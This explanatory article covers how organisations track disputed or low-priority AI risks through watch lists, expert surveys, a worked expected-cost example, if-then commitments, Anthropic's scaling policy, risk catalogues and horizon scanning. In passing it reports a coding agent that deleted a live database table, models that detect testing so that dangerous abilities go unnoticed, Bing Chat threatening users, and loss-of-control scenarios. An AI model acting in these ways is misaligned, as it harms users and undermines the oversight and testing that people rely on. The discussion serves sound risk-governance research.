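# Tracking AI risks that experts dispute or rank low

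## What it means to track a risk

Risk tracking is the practice of regularly reviewing a possible harm before anyone has committed to guarding against it. Drug regulators, water authorities and astronomers have done this for years. The practice is newer in artificial intelligence (AI), where it is used because evidence about the risks is incomplete. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), a survey of general-purpose AI that draws on more than 100 independent experts, separates documented harms from those that remain uncertain but could be severe. It describes an "evidence dilemma" for governments, which may lock in measures that do not work if they act too early, or leave society exposed if they wait for conclusive data. Governments, companies and laboratories can track these risks in the meantime.

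A hazard is something that could cause harm. A risk is a hazard together with how likely and how severe its harm is. Safety engineers have long made this distinction, and *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (Ziosi, Plueckebaum and colleagues, 2026) applies it to the most capable AI models. An AI model that can write working malware is a hazard. The size of the risk depends on factors such as who can use the model, which computers they attack and how well the owners defend them. So people can list a hazard years before anyone can sensibly estimate the risk.

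A risk is settled when enough people accept it that rules or safeguards already apply to it. A risk is contested when informed experts dispute its existence, likelihood, severity or importance. A risk is low-priority when a particular body has decided not to spend much on it for now, whether or not experts disagree about it. A watch list is a maintained list of hazards that someone reviews regularly but that do not yet trigger safeguards.

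### Contested is not the same as low priority

"Contested" and "low priority" are separate properties of a risk, though they are easy to confuse because both sound like reasons to do nothing. In *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, Saeri, Graham and colleagues (2026) asked 272 AI experts about 24 risks over the five years to 2030. They used the Delphi method, in which experts give ratings anonymously, read the ratings and reasons of the others, and may then revise their own. The severity scale ran from "negligible" to "catastrophic", which meant, for example, more than a million deaths or more than $100 billion in losses. The survey provides examples of risks that are only contested, only low priority, both, or neither.

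| | Experts largely agree about it | Experts dispute it |
|---|---|---|
| High priority | AI-assisted cyberattacks | Misalignment: AI systems that act against the goals of their designers or users |
| Low priority | Mild profanity from a chatbot | AI welfare: harm to AI systems themselves |

Cybercrime existed before AI, so experts can reason from past losses when they assess cyberattacks. The category that combines cyberattacks with weapons appeared most often among the panel's top three concerns (26.8% of experts chose it). Experts have no such record for misalignment. The panel still put the chance of a catastrophe from it by 2030 at 9% even if governments and companies take cost-effective precautions. That is not a low rating, but Saeri and colleagues list misalignment among the risks where opinion was most divided. Experts don't dispute that chatbots can produce profanity, but the survey's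 scale gives minor profanity as an example of negligible harm.

Experts rated AI welfare low, but a low rank can result from a survey's design. The scale covered ten areas of harm, and none of them included AI systems as something that could suffer harm. Experts were told to adapt the human rights column, and several commented that their ratings reflected this odd framing more than any view of the risk. Saeri and colleagues warn against reading the low scores as a judgement that the risk is unimportant.

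A risk's priority also depends on which institution is ranking it. According to *Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI* (2026), South Korea's AI safety institute includes "loss of control", in which nobody can direct or stop an AI system, in its mandate. Its American counterpart, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, focuses mainly on cybersecurity and on chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. Expert opinion is the same for both institutes, but their priorities differ, so the same hazard can sit in the upper right of the table for one and in the lower right for the other.

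A watch list is mainly for disputed risks. A disputed risk may turn out to be real, and a body that has put it aside needs some way of finding out. High-priority disputed risks also belong on the list as long as no safeguards apply to them, even if the body is spending heavily on research. Agreed but minor harms belong only if they could grow, for instance as more people use the technology, so mild profanity probably does not qualify. AI-assisted cyberattacks need no watch list because the debate is now about which defences to build.

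### Four things to disagree about

Two experts who disagree about an AI risk may disagree about whether any causal path leads to the harm, how likely it is, how bad it would be, or whether the outcome counts as harm at all. These questions call for different kinds of evidence, and people often argue about one while thinking they are arguing about another.

Members of the Delphi panel disagreed about how misalignment leads to harm. One held that harm comes from the human values that people build into a model, since AI has no goals of its own. Another answered with an anecdote from social media about a coding agent that deleted a table from a live database. This panellist argued that the agent did have a goal, because it was pursuing a subtask of something a person had asked for, and that while the damage to a small company might run to thousands of dollars, the same mistake in an aviation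 authority's passenger records would cause mayhem. Part of this disagreement is about the word "goal". Whether or not the word applies, the path to small harms looks plain, while the path to very large ones is open to argument. The panel split in a similar way over AI systems whose reasoning nobody can inspect. One expert thought this opacity posed no meaningful risk to society except by adding to other risks, while another blamed it for deaths that had already happened.

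Experts who disagree about loss of control usually disagree about how likely it is. ASIS International, an association of security professionals, reported in its summary of the 2026 safety report that some experts call the scenario implausible while others find it likely enough to worry about. Probability estimates can make such a disagreement look larger than it is. Saeri and colleagues note that forecasting tournaments have produced probabilities of 0.01% to 0.35% for an AI catastrophe by 2030, whereas their own panel's average for the risk from dangerous AI capabilities was 21.5%. But one of those tournaments defined a catastrophe as at least 800 million deaths, while the panel's threshold was one million deaths, or financial or social damage on a similar scale. The two groups may well disagree, but they were also estimating the likelihood of different events.

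Experts can agree on how a harm would come about and how likely it is, and still differ over how severe it would be. One panellist expected a growing population of narrow AI agents, each optimising for something limited such as profit or user engagement, and so foresaw many small misalignments that do real economic and social harm. Someone who expects a single superintelligent system will put more weight on extreme outcomes, whether good or catastrophic. The panel's typical estimates clustered around "substantial" harm, which for physical harm meant 1 to 99 casualties, but panellists differed sharply over the probability of catastrophe.

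People can also disagree about what counts as harm. Panellists could not agree whether the survey's entry on AI welfare referred to suffering in AI systems or to damage to people who wrongly believe that the systems suffer. One was more than 99.999% sure that the risk as described was nothing, but added that if AI systems can suffer, the total could exceed all the suffering of factory farming many times over. This panellist accepted that such suffering would matter and was judging its likelihood and severity. A person who thinks that only harm to humans counts would reject the entry however likely AI suffering was.

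### Missing facts and conflicting values

Two terms from risk governance, the study of how societies make decisions about risks, help to sort these disputes. Uncertainty is a lack of clear and reliable data, while ambiguity is a clash of perspectives, which is common where ethics or economic interests are at stake. The terms come from the International Risk Governance Council (IRGC), a Swiss non-profit active from 2003 to 2023, and from the framework that a team led by the risk researcher Ortwin Renn developed for it in 2005.

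The revised introduction to the framework, IRGC (2017), defines ambiguity broadly enough to include differing views about likelihood and severity, which blurs the line between the two terms. The council's older, narrower definition is more useful for a watch list. Under that definition, a risk is ambiguous when people interpret the same results differently, such as whether an outcome is bad, or when they agree about the outcome but disagree about whether society should tolerate it.

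One way to tell a dispute about missing facts from a dispute about values is to imagine that both sides receive every measurement they could ask for. If they would still disagree, values are driving the dispute, and further study will not end it. IRGC uses genetically modified crops in Europe as its example. Companies supplied evidence to support their products, but much of the public distrusted it and doubted that the crops brought lasting benefits. In 2015 the European Union let its member states restrict or ban the growing of crops that its own food safety authority had authorised. More company safety studies could not have produced this political settlement, because the dispute was partly about whom to trust and who stood to gain.

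Saeri and colleagues found the same split within their results. Disagreement over who is exposed to a risk is largely factual and could in principle be resolved by better evidence, while disagreement over who bears responsibility is largely about values. For example, whether data centre owners should answer for harms that arise when many AI agents interact depends on how one weighs direct causes against distant ones.

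Of the four kinds of dispute, those over causal paths and likelihood are mostly uncertainty, and the dispute over what counts as harm is mostly ambiguity. Disputes over severity involve both. We can treat the number of people an event would kill as a factual question, but it is a value judgment whether permanent authoritarian rule is as bad as one million deaths or closer to a hundred million. The Delphi team raised that doubt about its own scale. The dispute over AI welfare is also mixed, since whether a system can suffer is at least partly a factual question.

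For uncertain risks, IRGC recommends precaution, which means keeping important decisions reversible, and resilience, which means strengthening whatever the hazard might hit. For ambiguous risks, it recommends discussion among all the groups with a stake in the outcome. By the same reasoning, an entry that experts dispute on the facts needs measurements, while one they dispute on values needs a recorded decision about whose idea of harm the list will use, because another benchmark won't settle that dispute.

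### What each status obliges people to do

A settled risk has a threshold and consequences for crossing it. According to Ziosi and colleagues, American aviation rules limit the probability of failures that would prevent a safe flight and landing to one in a billion per flight-hour. British nuclear regulators treat a risk of death above one in 10,000 per plant-year as unacceptable, and one below one in a million as broadly acceptable. AI developers seldom have probabilities that reliable, so they mostly use capability thresholds, which are levels of performance that trigger specific safeguards once a model reaches them. Ziosi and colleagues consider this a rough stand-in, because a capability shows that harm is possible but leaves out much of what makes it likely, such as who the attackers are. With either kind of threshold, someone must have the power to delay, restrict or stop a release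 if a model crosses it before the safeguards are ready.

A tracked risk carries lighter duties. It needs an owner (a named person or team responsible for it), a review date, and indicators, which are observations chosen in advance because they would raise or lower belief in the hazard. The owner may also set a trigger, a result that, as soon as it appears, obliges someone to review the hazard or act on it. None of these duties requires a company to hold back a product. Some AI companies keep such risks in a separate tier of their risk frameworks, with its own entry test and duties. In one of its standards, the US National Institute of Standards and Technology asks organisations to consider ways of tracking risks that they cannot yet measure well.

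High ratings alone do not move a risk from the lighter set of duties to the heavier one. The Delphi panel gave 18 of the 24 risks at least a 10% chance of catastrophe within five years if companies and governments carry on as they are, which would be intolerable under many risk frameworks. But these figures are averages of expert opinion, from a panel that may over-represent worried experts, and they are not binding until an organisation accepts them and writes a rule.

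IRGC sorts risks into acceptable ones that need no reduction, tolerable ones that people may take with precautions, and intolerable ones that they must avoid. A tracked risk doesn't fit any of these categories yet, because nobody has finished judging it. Unless it has an owner and a date, people will tend to treat it as acceptable by default.

The North Sea herring fishery illustrates what the duties add. The fishery collapsed in 1975 after regulators ignored early signs that stocks were very low. It reopened in 1981 with better monitoring, and when the signs returned in 1995, regulators quickly imposed quotas. By 2003 the stock had recovered without even a temporary closure. IRGC credits what scientists had learned from earlier collapses and the involvement of fishermen and the industry in the decision. The comparison is limited because overfishing is far better understood than most AI hazards,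 but there were warning signs both times, and the difference was how people responded to them.

IRGC also describes a formal version of this habit, called planned adaptive regulation. A regulator writes a rule, schedules its revision from the start, monitors how the rule performs and pays for research to inform the next version. American air quality standards work this way, and so does some European drug licensing. The council found that the full combination was still rare.

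### The working cycle

Textbook risk management goes through planning, identification, analysis, evaluation and mitigation. A watch list repeats the stages before mitigation. Ziosi and colleagues left monitoring and review out of their survey to keep it manageable, but these are most of the work of keeping a watch list. That work has four steps, which loss of control can illustrate.

To list a hazard, someone first writes an entry describing its scope, the assumptions behind it and how it was identified, and keeps the old versions so that later readers can see what changed. Several experts then rate the hazard by judging how likely and how severe the harm is, often through expert elicitation, a structured way of collecting such judgements as probabilities. The entry records where the experts disagree and which of the four questions each disagreement concerns.

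The owner of a risk is responsible for measuring it between reviews. *Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI* finds loss-of-control scenarios only weakly plausible but still argues for continued monitoring as AI models become more autonomous, particularly of the component abilities that would make such a scenario possible. Any indicator can go off when the hazard is not real or not growing, so the owner has to check a signal before passing it on.

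Moving is the decision that the other steps inform. On the review date, or earlier if a trigger is met, someone with the authority moves the hazard to a tier with more duties or one with fewer, drops it, or leaves it where it is and sets the next review date.

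## When watching is better than acting, and when it is worse

An organisation that learns of a hazard can ignore it, watch it or act on it at once. One way to choose is to compare the expected cost of each option, which is the sum of the costs of its possible outcomes, each multiplied by its probability. The example below uses made-up numbers, which could be in millions of dollars or any other unit that measures both harm and spending.

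### A worked example

Suppose a hazard has a 5% chance of being real and would cause a loss of 1,000 if nobody acted. Ignoring it has an expected cost of 50 (5% of 1,000). Acting now costs 60, which the organisation pays whether or not the hazard is real, and prevents 90% of the loss. That leaves a 5% chance of losing 100, so the expected cost of acting is 65 (60 plus 5% of 100). If these were the only two options, ignoring the hazard would be better.

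Watching costs 2. When the hazard is real, the watchers notice it in time 80% of the time. When it isn't, they raise a false alarm 10% of the time. After any alarm the organisation spends 60 on a late response, which prevents 70% of the loss if the hazard is real. The expected cost has four parts:

- 2 for the watching itself
- 14.4 for a real hazard caught in time (a 4% chance of spending 60 and still losing 300)
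- 10 for a real hazard missed (a 1% chance of losing 1,000)
- 5.7 for a false alarm (a 9.5% chance of spending 60 on nothing)

Watching is the cheapest option by some way, with a total of 32.1, even though only about 30% of alarms point to a real hazard. Responding to an alarm costs 60, while a 30% chance of preventing a loss of 700 is worth about 207.

Now suppose the watchers catch a real hazard only 20% of the time, and a late response prevents only 20% of the loss. After an alarm, the chance that the hazard is real is now just under 10%, and a response would save 200 if it is. Responding is therefore worth about 19 on average but costs 60, so the organisation should ignore the alarm and has no reason to install one. Watching costs 52, which is the 50 from ignoring the hazard plus the 2 spent on watching.

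| Expected cost | 5% chance, good watch | 5% chance, poor watch | 10% chance, good watch | 10% chance, poor watch |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ignore | 50 | 50 | 100 | 100 |
| Act now | 65 | 65 | 70 | 70 |
| Watch | 32.1 | 52 | 56.2 | 102 |

If two organisations both put a hazard's probability at 10%, the one with a good watch should keep watching and the one with a poor watch should act immediately. Timely warning and a workable late response matter as much as probability, and a watch needs both. Watching costs 51.3 if detection alone falls to 20%, and 52 if late prevention alone does. In either case, watching is worse than ignoring the hazard.

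By the same arithmetic, watching with the good watch has the lowest expected loss when the probability is between about 1.5% and 13.6%. With no watch, the organisation should ignore the hazard if the probability is below 6.7% and act if it is higher.

### Harm that nobody can undo

The example assumes that the organisation can pay for a loss and carry on, but some losses are permanent. If a developer publishes the weights of a dangerous model (the numbers that make up the trained system), people can copy them and nobody can recall the copies. When harm is irreversible, watching for the harm itself is useless because any response comes too late. The watchers have to look for something earlier, such as the ability that would make the harm possible. Where everything is at stake, an organisation may reasonably spend more than the expected-cost calculation supports, since it would have no later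 chance to recover from a loss.

Option value is economists' term for the benefit of keeping a choice open until better information arrives. In the first version of the example it is 17.9, the difference between watching (32.1) and the best option that doesn't wait for information (50). With AI, option value can be a reason to act early, since irreversible harm removes options. It can also be a reason to wait, or to pass a law that expires, if legislators would struggle to repeal a permanent one.

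Winter and Bullock, in *Radical Optionality*, apply this idea to governments. They want governments to prepare to regulate AI before deciding whether to do so. Governments would collect information from developers, protect whistleblowers, hire people who can test models, and write legal definitions that officials can update quickly. Their main reason is that this capacity takes years to build, so a government that starts only when the danger is obvious will be too late to respond effectively. They expect the burden on companies to be negligible. That seems right for most of their proposals but doubtful for mandatory government testing before release, which can delay a product.

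David Collingridge, a British scholar of technology policy, described the general problem, now called the Collingridge dilemma, in *The Social Control of Technology* (1980). While a technology is new, people can change it easily but don't know what harm it will do. By the time they know, businesses and habits depend on it, and changing it is slow and expensive. In the worked example's terms, detection improves over time but late prevention becomes less effective, so there may be no good moment to act. Collingridge advised preferring decisions that people can easily correct later.

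Fast adoption leaves less time between the two stages. The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI (2026), which the UN General Assembly created in 2025, notes that the internet took about 15 years after the World Wide Web arrived to reach a billion users, while ChatGPT reached 100 million in two months. The two figures measure different things, but people came to depend on chatbots before anyone had studied them for long.

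### How much evidence to ask for

The *International AI Safety Report 2026* describes an "evidence dilemma" much like Collingridge's, and the UN panel uses the same term. Yoshua Bengio chaired the report and co-chairs the panel, so their agreement is less independent than it looks.

The two reports add detail on why good watching is difficult. Developers design most of the safety tests for their own models and largely choose which results governments see. Many models now score almost perfectly on standard tests, so these tests can't distinguish a very capable model from a better one. Models can also increasingly detect when someone is testing them, and the safety report warns that dangerous abilities could go unnoticed before release as a result. These problems all lower the detection rate. The panel still calls the dilemma "serious but not insurmountable", and points to tests in more realistic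 settings, methods for examining the inside of a model, and monitoring after release.

Neither report recommends particular policies. Others have debated what governments should do in the meantime, often focusing on how much evidence a rule needs. In *A Path for Science- and Evidence-based AI Policy* (2024), Rishi Bommasani and 16 co-authors propose a high standard of evidence for "highly committal" policies. They ask for research on marginal risk, the risk that AI adds beyond what people can already do with existing tools, and for a blueprint that matches policies to different conditions in society.

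*Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy* (Casper, Krueger and Hadfield-Menell, 2025) replies that the available evidence is a biased sample, partly because companies publish what suits them. In 2023, Microsoft's Bing Chat threatened some of its users, and Microsoft never published a report on what had gone wrong. Researchers also tend to study what is easy to measure. They can easily train a model not to make openly hostile statements about a group, but subtler biases remain. And when disasters are rare, a record without one is weak evidence of safety. The space shuttle *Challenger* completed nine flights before it broke apart in 1986. A shuttle with a one in ten chance of disaster on every flight would complete nine flights safely about 39% of the time.

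Casper and colleagues distinguish substantive rules, which limit what developers may do with their systems, from process rules, which govern how they go about it, for instance by requiring them to register large models or report serious incidents. This distinction settles part of the dispute. Thin evidence can be a fair reason to postpone a substantive rule, but it is a reason to adopt a process rule at once, because the process rule produces the missing evidence. Casper and colleagues list 15 process measures, and found in February 2025 that the European Union had nine fully in place, while the United States and Britain had one each.

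In the worked example, process rules make watching more effective by improving detection. If a late response prevents 70% of the loss, raising detection from 20% to 80% cuts the cost of watching from 51.3 to 32.1 units, so better detection would be worth up to 19 units. That supports registration and incident reports, which are cheap, but it may not support every measure on the list. The paper's claim that process rules often lack a substantial downside is more plausible for a registration form than for a full outside risk assessment.

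The two groups also agree more than readers would expect from their papers' titles. Bommasani and co-authors call for a registry, incident reporting and monitoring, although Casper and colleagues complain that these proposals give regulators no particular role. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025), to which Bommasani contributed, counts careful analysis as well as experiments as evidence, and recommends policies that generate more of it. Casper and colleagues also point out that five of the 2024 article's 17 authors had industry ties that it did not disclose. It should have, but those ties don't show that its argument is wrong.

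### Precaution and its critics

The precautionary principle is the best-known argument for acting before the evidence is conclusive. In the version governments adopted in the 1992 Rio Declaration, a lack of full scientific certainty is no reason to postpone cost-effective measures against serious or irreversible environmental damage. Applied to AI, the principle could mean strict testing before release or a halt to some kinds of research. This goes further than IRGC's advice to keep important decisions reversible, since a halt might be hard to reverse.

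In the worked example, the case for precaution is strongest when watching works poorly, as it almost always does when harm is irreversible. Acting now is then better even at a probability of only 10%. But the legal scholar Cass Sunstein has argued that strict versions of the precautionary principle rule out every option, because inaction carries risks too. Winter and Bullock add that heavy rules could drive AI development to countries with less oversight and delay AI's benefits. They also say the principle gives little help in choosing what to regulate, since it starts from uncertainty about what the risks are.

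The computer scientists Sayash Kapoor and Arvind Narayanan leave room for precaution, but they argue in *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention?* (2026) that a measure needs a stronger justification when it responds to harm that hasn't happened yet, restricts people who wouldn't cause the harm, or bypasses the normal process of making law. They recall that the US government once restricted exports of encryption software and investigated a programmer for releasing some, because it feared that criminals would use it. The government later dropped the restrictions, and online banking and shopping now depend on encryption.

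Many precautions are more modest than a ban. According to the safety report, several companies added safeguards to models they released in 2025 because their tests could not rule out that the models would help novices develop biological weapons, although nobody had shown that the models were dangerous. These safeguards are much easier to defend than a ban because the companies could still sell the models and could loosen the safeguards if the worry proved unfounded.

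### Resilience

Narayanan and Kapoor also object to the worked example's whole method. In *AI as Normal Technology* (Knight First Amendment Institute, 2025), they argue that nobody has a sound basis for the probabilities. Insurers can estimate the risk of car accidents from records of past ones, and poker players can work out odds from the rules, but AI catastrophes have neither a record nor a precise model. Estimates often differ by a factor of ten or more. The effects of policies are also so uncertain that nobody knows whether some of them would help or do harm.

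This objection is a good reason not to treat 32.1 as an answer, but a weaker reason to give up the comparison, which is more useful for finding out which assumptions matter. The good watch is still the best option at any probability from 2% to 12%, so disagreement within that range doesn't change the choice. The objection does apply when estimates are spread as widely as the forecasts of an AI catastrophe described earlier, since they could justify ignoring, watching or acting.

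Narayanan and Kapoor don't expect the camps to agree, and they don't think a compromise will work either. Limiting powerful AI to a few companies might help to contain a superintelligent system, but it would also concentrate power, which they consider a more pressing danger. They recommend resilience, which means preparing society to limit damage whatever its source. Examples in their 2026 essay include screening orders for synthetic DNA and paying security experts to find flaws in the software of hospitals, power grids and technology companies. They count early warning systems among the measures that help whichever camp is right, so an inexpensive watch list fits their approach.

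Resilience makes a late response more effective and, unlike a better alarm, reduces the loss from hazards that the watchers miss. But it offers little protection against a harm from which nobody recovers. Narayanan and Kapoor accept that some forms of resilience, such as encouraging open releases of models, could make a superintelligent system harder to control. Governments have also been slow to invest in resilience. Narayanan and Kapoor say this is because many agencies and businesses would have to cooperate, whereas a president can restrict AI companies with a single order.

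### If-then commitments

Another proposal is to agree on the response before warning signs appear. Holden Karnofsky, who helped develop the idea in 2023, explains it in the Carnegie Endowment's *If-Then Commitments for AI Risk Reduction* (2024). Under an if-then commitment, if an AI model has a certain capability, certain protections must be in place, and the developer will delay the model if necessary until they are.

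His main example concerns chemical and biological weapons. The "if" is a model that could advise a malicious person well enough to give them a substantial chance, perhaps more than 10%, of making and releasing a weapon that causes a catastrophe. He imagines this person having a college education, about $50,000 and six months, but no relevant expertise. The "then" is that the developer may offer the model only in ways that reliably stop a determined person from getting such advice, and must store it where terrorists would be very unlikely to steal it.

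People who think this capability is close can support the commitment because they expect protections soon, while people who think it is decades away can support it because they expect to pay for little more than testing. They can disagree about the date as long as they agree on what the capability would look like and what it would require. That question is narrower, but not always easy to settle.

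Tests can miss hazards, so Karnofsky suggests leaving a buffer by acting when a model seems close to the threshold. This catches more real hazards but also raises more false alarms. In the worked example, each extra percentage point of detection reduces losses by 0.32, and each extra point of false alarms increases them by 0.57, so a buffer is worthwhile only if it raises detection nearly twice as much as it raises false alarms. The ratio depends on the stakes, and a larger possible loss would justify a wider buffer.

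Karnofsky also says that these commitments work best for a small number of distinct, preventable catastrophes. When harm builds up through many small incidents, no single event would make a good "if", and he thinks it may be better to notice the trend and react. A watch list can include these gradual harms too, but its owner will have to rely more on review dates than on triggers.

### Is a watch list an excuse for delay?

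The most serious complaint against watching is that it lets people look responsible while they do nothing. Casper and colleagues describe how industries fought regulation on tobacco, acid rain, ozone depletion and climate change by insisting that the science wasn't settled. S. J. Green, a former head of research at British American Tobacco who had helped with its campaign, later wrote that a demand for scientific proof "is always a formula for inaction and delay".

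A company could also use a watch list to stall, by pointing to an entry, an owner and a review date whenever anyone asked what it was doing. But not everyone who asks for more evidence is stalling, and the worked example suggests how to tell. Waiting makes sense only if someone is collecting the evidence and a late response would still work. The tobacco companies would have failed the second condition, since people were dying while they waited.

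The usual reply is that triggers fixed in advance limit delay, because people have already debated what to do. The best evidence comes from Anthropic, the maker of the Claude models, whose Responsible Scaling Policy of September 2023 was the first of its kind. According to GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, the company committed to pausing if it could not put adequate protections in place before its models reached the next level of capability.

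The trigger worked at first. In May 2025 Anthropic turned on stricter protections against misuse for chemical and biological weapons because it could no longer make a good case that the risk was low, without waiting for proof that the risk was high. Karnofsky, who joined the company in January 2025, writes in *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* (2026) that without something very like the policy, Anthropic's models would not have become as resistant to "jailbreaks" (tricks that get a model to break its rules). He worked on the policy, but his account is plausible because the work needed many teams with other priorities to cooperate.

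The next levels went less well. Anthropic (2026) describes a "zone of ambiguity". Its models passed most of the quick tests of biological knowledge, so it couldn't argue that the risk was low, but the tests were too weak to show that the risk was high. A long laboratory trial that it supported also gave ambiguous results, and by the time such studies finish, more powerful models are available. The required response had also become much more demanding. The higher levels would probably have required protection against the most capable state hackers, which the research organisation RAND considers impossible at present. Karnofsky reports "an enormous amount of pressure" to find that models had not crossed the line, though he doesn't think the company made unreasonable decisions.

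In February 2026 Anthropic dropped its implied promise to pause even if its rivals did not. It now publishes goals, grades its own progress towards them, and reports on its models' risks every three to six months, with outside review in some circumstances. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, treats this as a matter of trust, because the company abandoned a commitment not to go ahead when that would be dangerous. Karnofsky answers that he never meant these policies to make one company stop while its rivals continued, and his 2024 essay discussed escape clauses for that situation. A reader of *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* replied that its definition of the commitments mentions delay without any such exception.

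In the worked example, responding to an alarm from the good watch costs 60 and prevents an expected loss of about 207. The response is clearly worthwhile if society as a whole bears both. But a company bears the whole cost of its response and only some of the loss. If its share of the loss is below about 29%, it will save money by explaining the alarm away, even if everyone involved is honest about the figures. A rival that ignores the hazard adds to the pressure to do so, because a company that pauses also loses customers.

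So a trigger limits delay only when the losses from responding are bearable and the rule says what to do about an unclear result. It also matters who interprets the result. Karnofsky wrote in 2024 that voluntary commitments alone were unlikely to keep risks low and that regulation would have to follow. Such regulation could take the form of a treaty in which governments agree to act together when a model crosses an agreed threshold. A commenter on *Proposing the Conditional AI Safety Treaty* objected that this still means racing to the brink and hoping to stop there. An outside regulator would at least have reason to count the whole loss, but it would need people who can judge the tests. The UN panel finds that most governments, even in advanced economies, don't have enough of them.

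## How hazards get on to a watch list

An organisation builds its watch list by gathering suggestions, merging those that describe the same hazard, applying an entry test, and writing an entry for each hazard that passes.

Most candidates for a watch list come from catalogues of risks, collections of past incidents, and horizon scans, in which experts look for emerging problems. Each source misses different hazards, so an organisation that relies on only one will have predictable gaps in its list.

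### Catalogues

A search for hazards can start with the AI Risk Repository, which compiles existing catalogues of AI risks. Researchers at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) and elsewhere first released it in August 2024. To build it, Slattery, Saeri and colleagues (*The AI Risk Repository*, 2024) searched an academic database and seven collections of unreviewed papers for documents that classify AI risks, which gave them more than 17,000 results to screen. Software used their screening decisions to move likely matches up the queue. At first it left one of four papers that they already knew to be essential several thousand places down, so they switched to another model, which brought the paper up almost at once. They also followed citations and asked authors which documents the search had missed.

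The first version of the MIT AI Risk Repository held about 770 risks from 43 documents. In December 2025, the repository's *Repository Update* announced a fourth version, which added nine documents and about 200 risks. The MIT AI Risk Initiative's page *What are the risks of Artificial Intelligence?* gives the current total as more than 1,700 risks from 74 documents, in seven domains and 24 subdomains. Saeri and colleagues' Delphi panel rated the same 24 subdomains.

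The 1,700 entries include repeats because the team copied each risk in its author's own words, so a hazard that 40 documents mention can appear 40 times. Drawing on many documents is still useful for breadth. Among the 65 documents in the 2025 edition, the average one covered eight of the 24 subdomains and the broadest covered 19. An organisation that borrowed a single published list would typically miss two-thirds of the subdomains.

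The repository is likely to add new hazards late. The team left out papers that covered only one category of risk, one industry or one country, and anything not in English. Researchers often describe a new hazard in a paper about that hazard alone, so the hazard won't reach the repository until somebody includes it in a broader classification. Only two of the 65 documents discussed AI welfare, for instance. The repository also has no ratings of likelihood or severity, and Slattery and colleagues warn that including a risk does not mean endorsing it.

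### Incident collections

The AI Incident Database collects reports of things that have already gone wrong, as does the AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor run by the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD). The OECD defines an AI incident as an event in which the development, use or malfunction of an AI system leads to actual harm, such as injury, disrupted infrastructure, a breach of human rights or damage to property. An AI hazard is an event or circumstance that could plausibly lead to an incident. For example, a fatal dose recommended by a hospital's AI system is a hazard if a nurse notices in time and an incident if the patient receives it.

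This use of "hazard" is narrower than the safety engineer's, because in practice the monitor needs something a journalist could report. But near misses are valuable to a watch list because they can show, before anyone is hurt, how a harm would happen.

Researchers can find candidates for a watch list by looking for patterns in reported incidents. Two of the documents added to the MIT AI Risk Repository in December 2025 did this. One sorted 499 reported failures of generative AI by the type of harm, how it happened and who suffered it. The other analyzed 135 incidents with chatbots.

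Ziosi and colleagues point out that many AI incident databases depend on voluntary reports, so they may contain the events that attracted the most attention rather than the most likely or most severe ones. A rise in entries could then reflect more failures or only more interest from journalists. Gradual harms are also easy to miss. If doctors slowly lose a skill because an AI system does the work, there may never be an event to report.

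A more basic limit is that a record of past incidents cannot contain a type of harm that has never happened, however good the reporting. Ziosi and colleagues compare relying on such records to predicting financial markets from past performance, and they list the search for unprecedented events as an open problem.

Engineers have methods for imagining failures that nobody has seen. In a hazard and operability study, a team goes through a system part by part and asks what would happen if each quantity were absent, too large or too small. For an AI agent that pays invoices, they would ask what would happen if it paid nothing, paid twice or paid late. In a fishbone analysis, the team starts from the harm and works backwards to possible causes. Both methods are worth trying, but engineers designed many such methods for systems with clear boundaries, and a general-purpose AI model has few. Fishbone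 analysis is also poorly suited to feedback, such as rival companies each cutting corners because the others do.

### Horizon scanning

Sutherland (2009) defines horizon scanning as a systematic search for early trends, opportunities and risks that may affect whether an organisation meets its goals. Bill Sutherland, a conservation scientist at Cambridge, took it up after biofuel policy caught conservationists by surprise. In 2006 President George W. Bush announced a programme to promote biofuels, and the European Union followed with similar policies. Sutherland and Ockendon (2019), in *Conservation issues on the horizon*, recall that conservationists had not discussed the possible environmental harm, which became apparent only much later. They thought the profession could have foreseen the problem if anyone had been looking.

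Sutherland and his collaborators have run a horizon scan every year since 2009. *A horizon scan of biological conservation issues for 2026*, by Sutherland, Butchart and colleagues, describes the latest procedure in enough detail for others to copy. Twenty-six scientists, practitioners and policymakers consulted an estimated 700 people and submitted 96 issues. The organisers removed six issues outside the scan's scope and merged two pairs of duplicates, which left 88.

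Each participant then privately scored every issue from 1 to 1,000 for novelty and potential impact. The organisers gave participants the issues in three different orders, so that tired scorers would not all neglect the same ones. They converted the scores to ranks and, after a few substitutions, chose 35 issues for discussion. Before the meeting, each participant researched four or five issues that others had submitted. The group debated all 35, scored them privately again, and published the 15 with the highest median ranks. Using the median prevented one enthusiast from pushing an issue far up the list.

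Participants can change their minds after hearing an argument without having to back down in front of colleagues. The organisers noticed that someone had used generative AI to prepare two of the issues, and scrutinised them more closely. Neither reached the final 15. In 2019 the annual budget was £9,000, which presumably excludes most of the participants' time.

Ten years after the first scan, some of its organisers reviewed the 15 issues it had listed. In *Ten years on*, Sutherland, Fleishman and colleagues (2019) judged that five had had widespread effects, six moderate effects and one little effect, while three had not emerged. Microplastic pollution was one of the five with widespread effects. In a 2010 survey of conservation organisations, 77% of those asked had not heard of it, so the scan had not simply repeated what everyone knew.

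Eleven out of 15 is a good record, but the organisers were assessing their own scan. The review would be more convincing if it had also followed the issues that the first scan rejected, some of which may have grown just as much, and identified important problems that nobody submitted. The four issues that grew little are less of a concern, because watching a hazard that never grows takes little effort. If every issue on the list had grown, the selection would probably have been too cautious.

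It can also be hard to tell whether an entry came true. The 2016 scan listed artificial superintelligence, and the 2026 paper counts this as an issue that has developed rapidly. But its evidence is that conservationists now use AI to identify species and process recordings, which falls well short of superintelligence. The 2016 scan also listed unregulated fishing in the central Arctic Ocean. An international agreement that took effect in 2021 prevents such fishing for at least 16 years, so government action may be why the hazard did not grow. Sutherland and colleagues accept that they cannot tell whether listing an issue changes what happens to it.

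Experts may list the right hazard but misjudge its effects, so a watch list is of little use unless it also explains how each hazard could cause harm. *A 2026 horizon scan for biodiversity conservation in South Africa* reports that, before the Covid-19 pandemic, the country's 2020 scan had identified diseases that spread from animals to people, but its participants had not considered how a pandemic might affect conservation.

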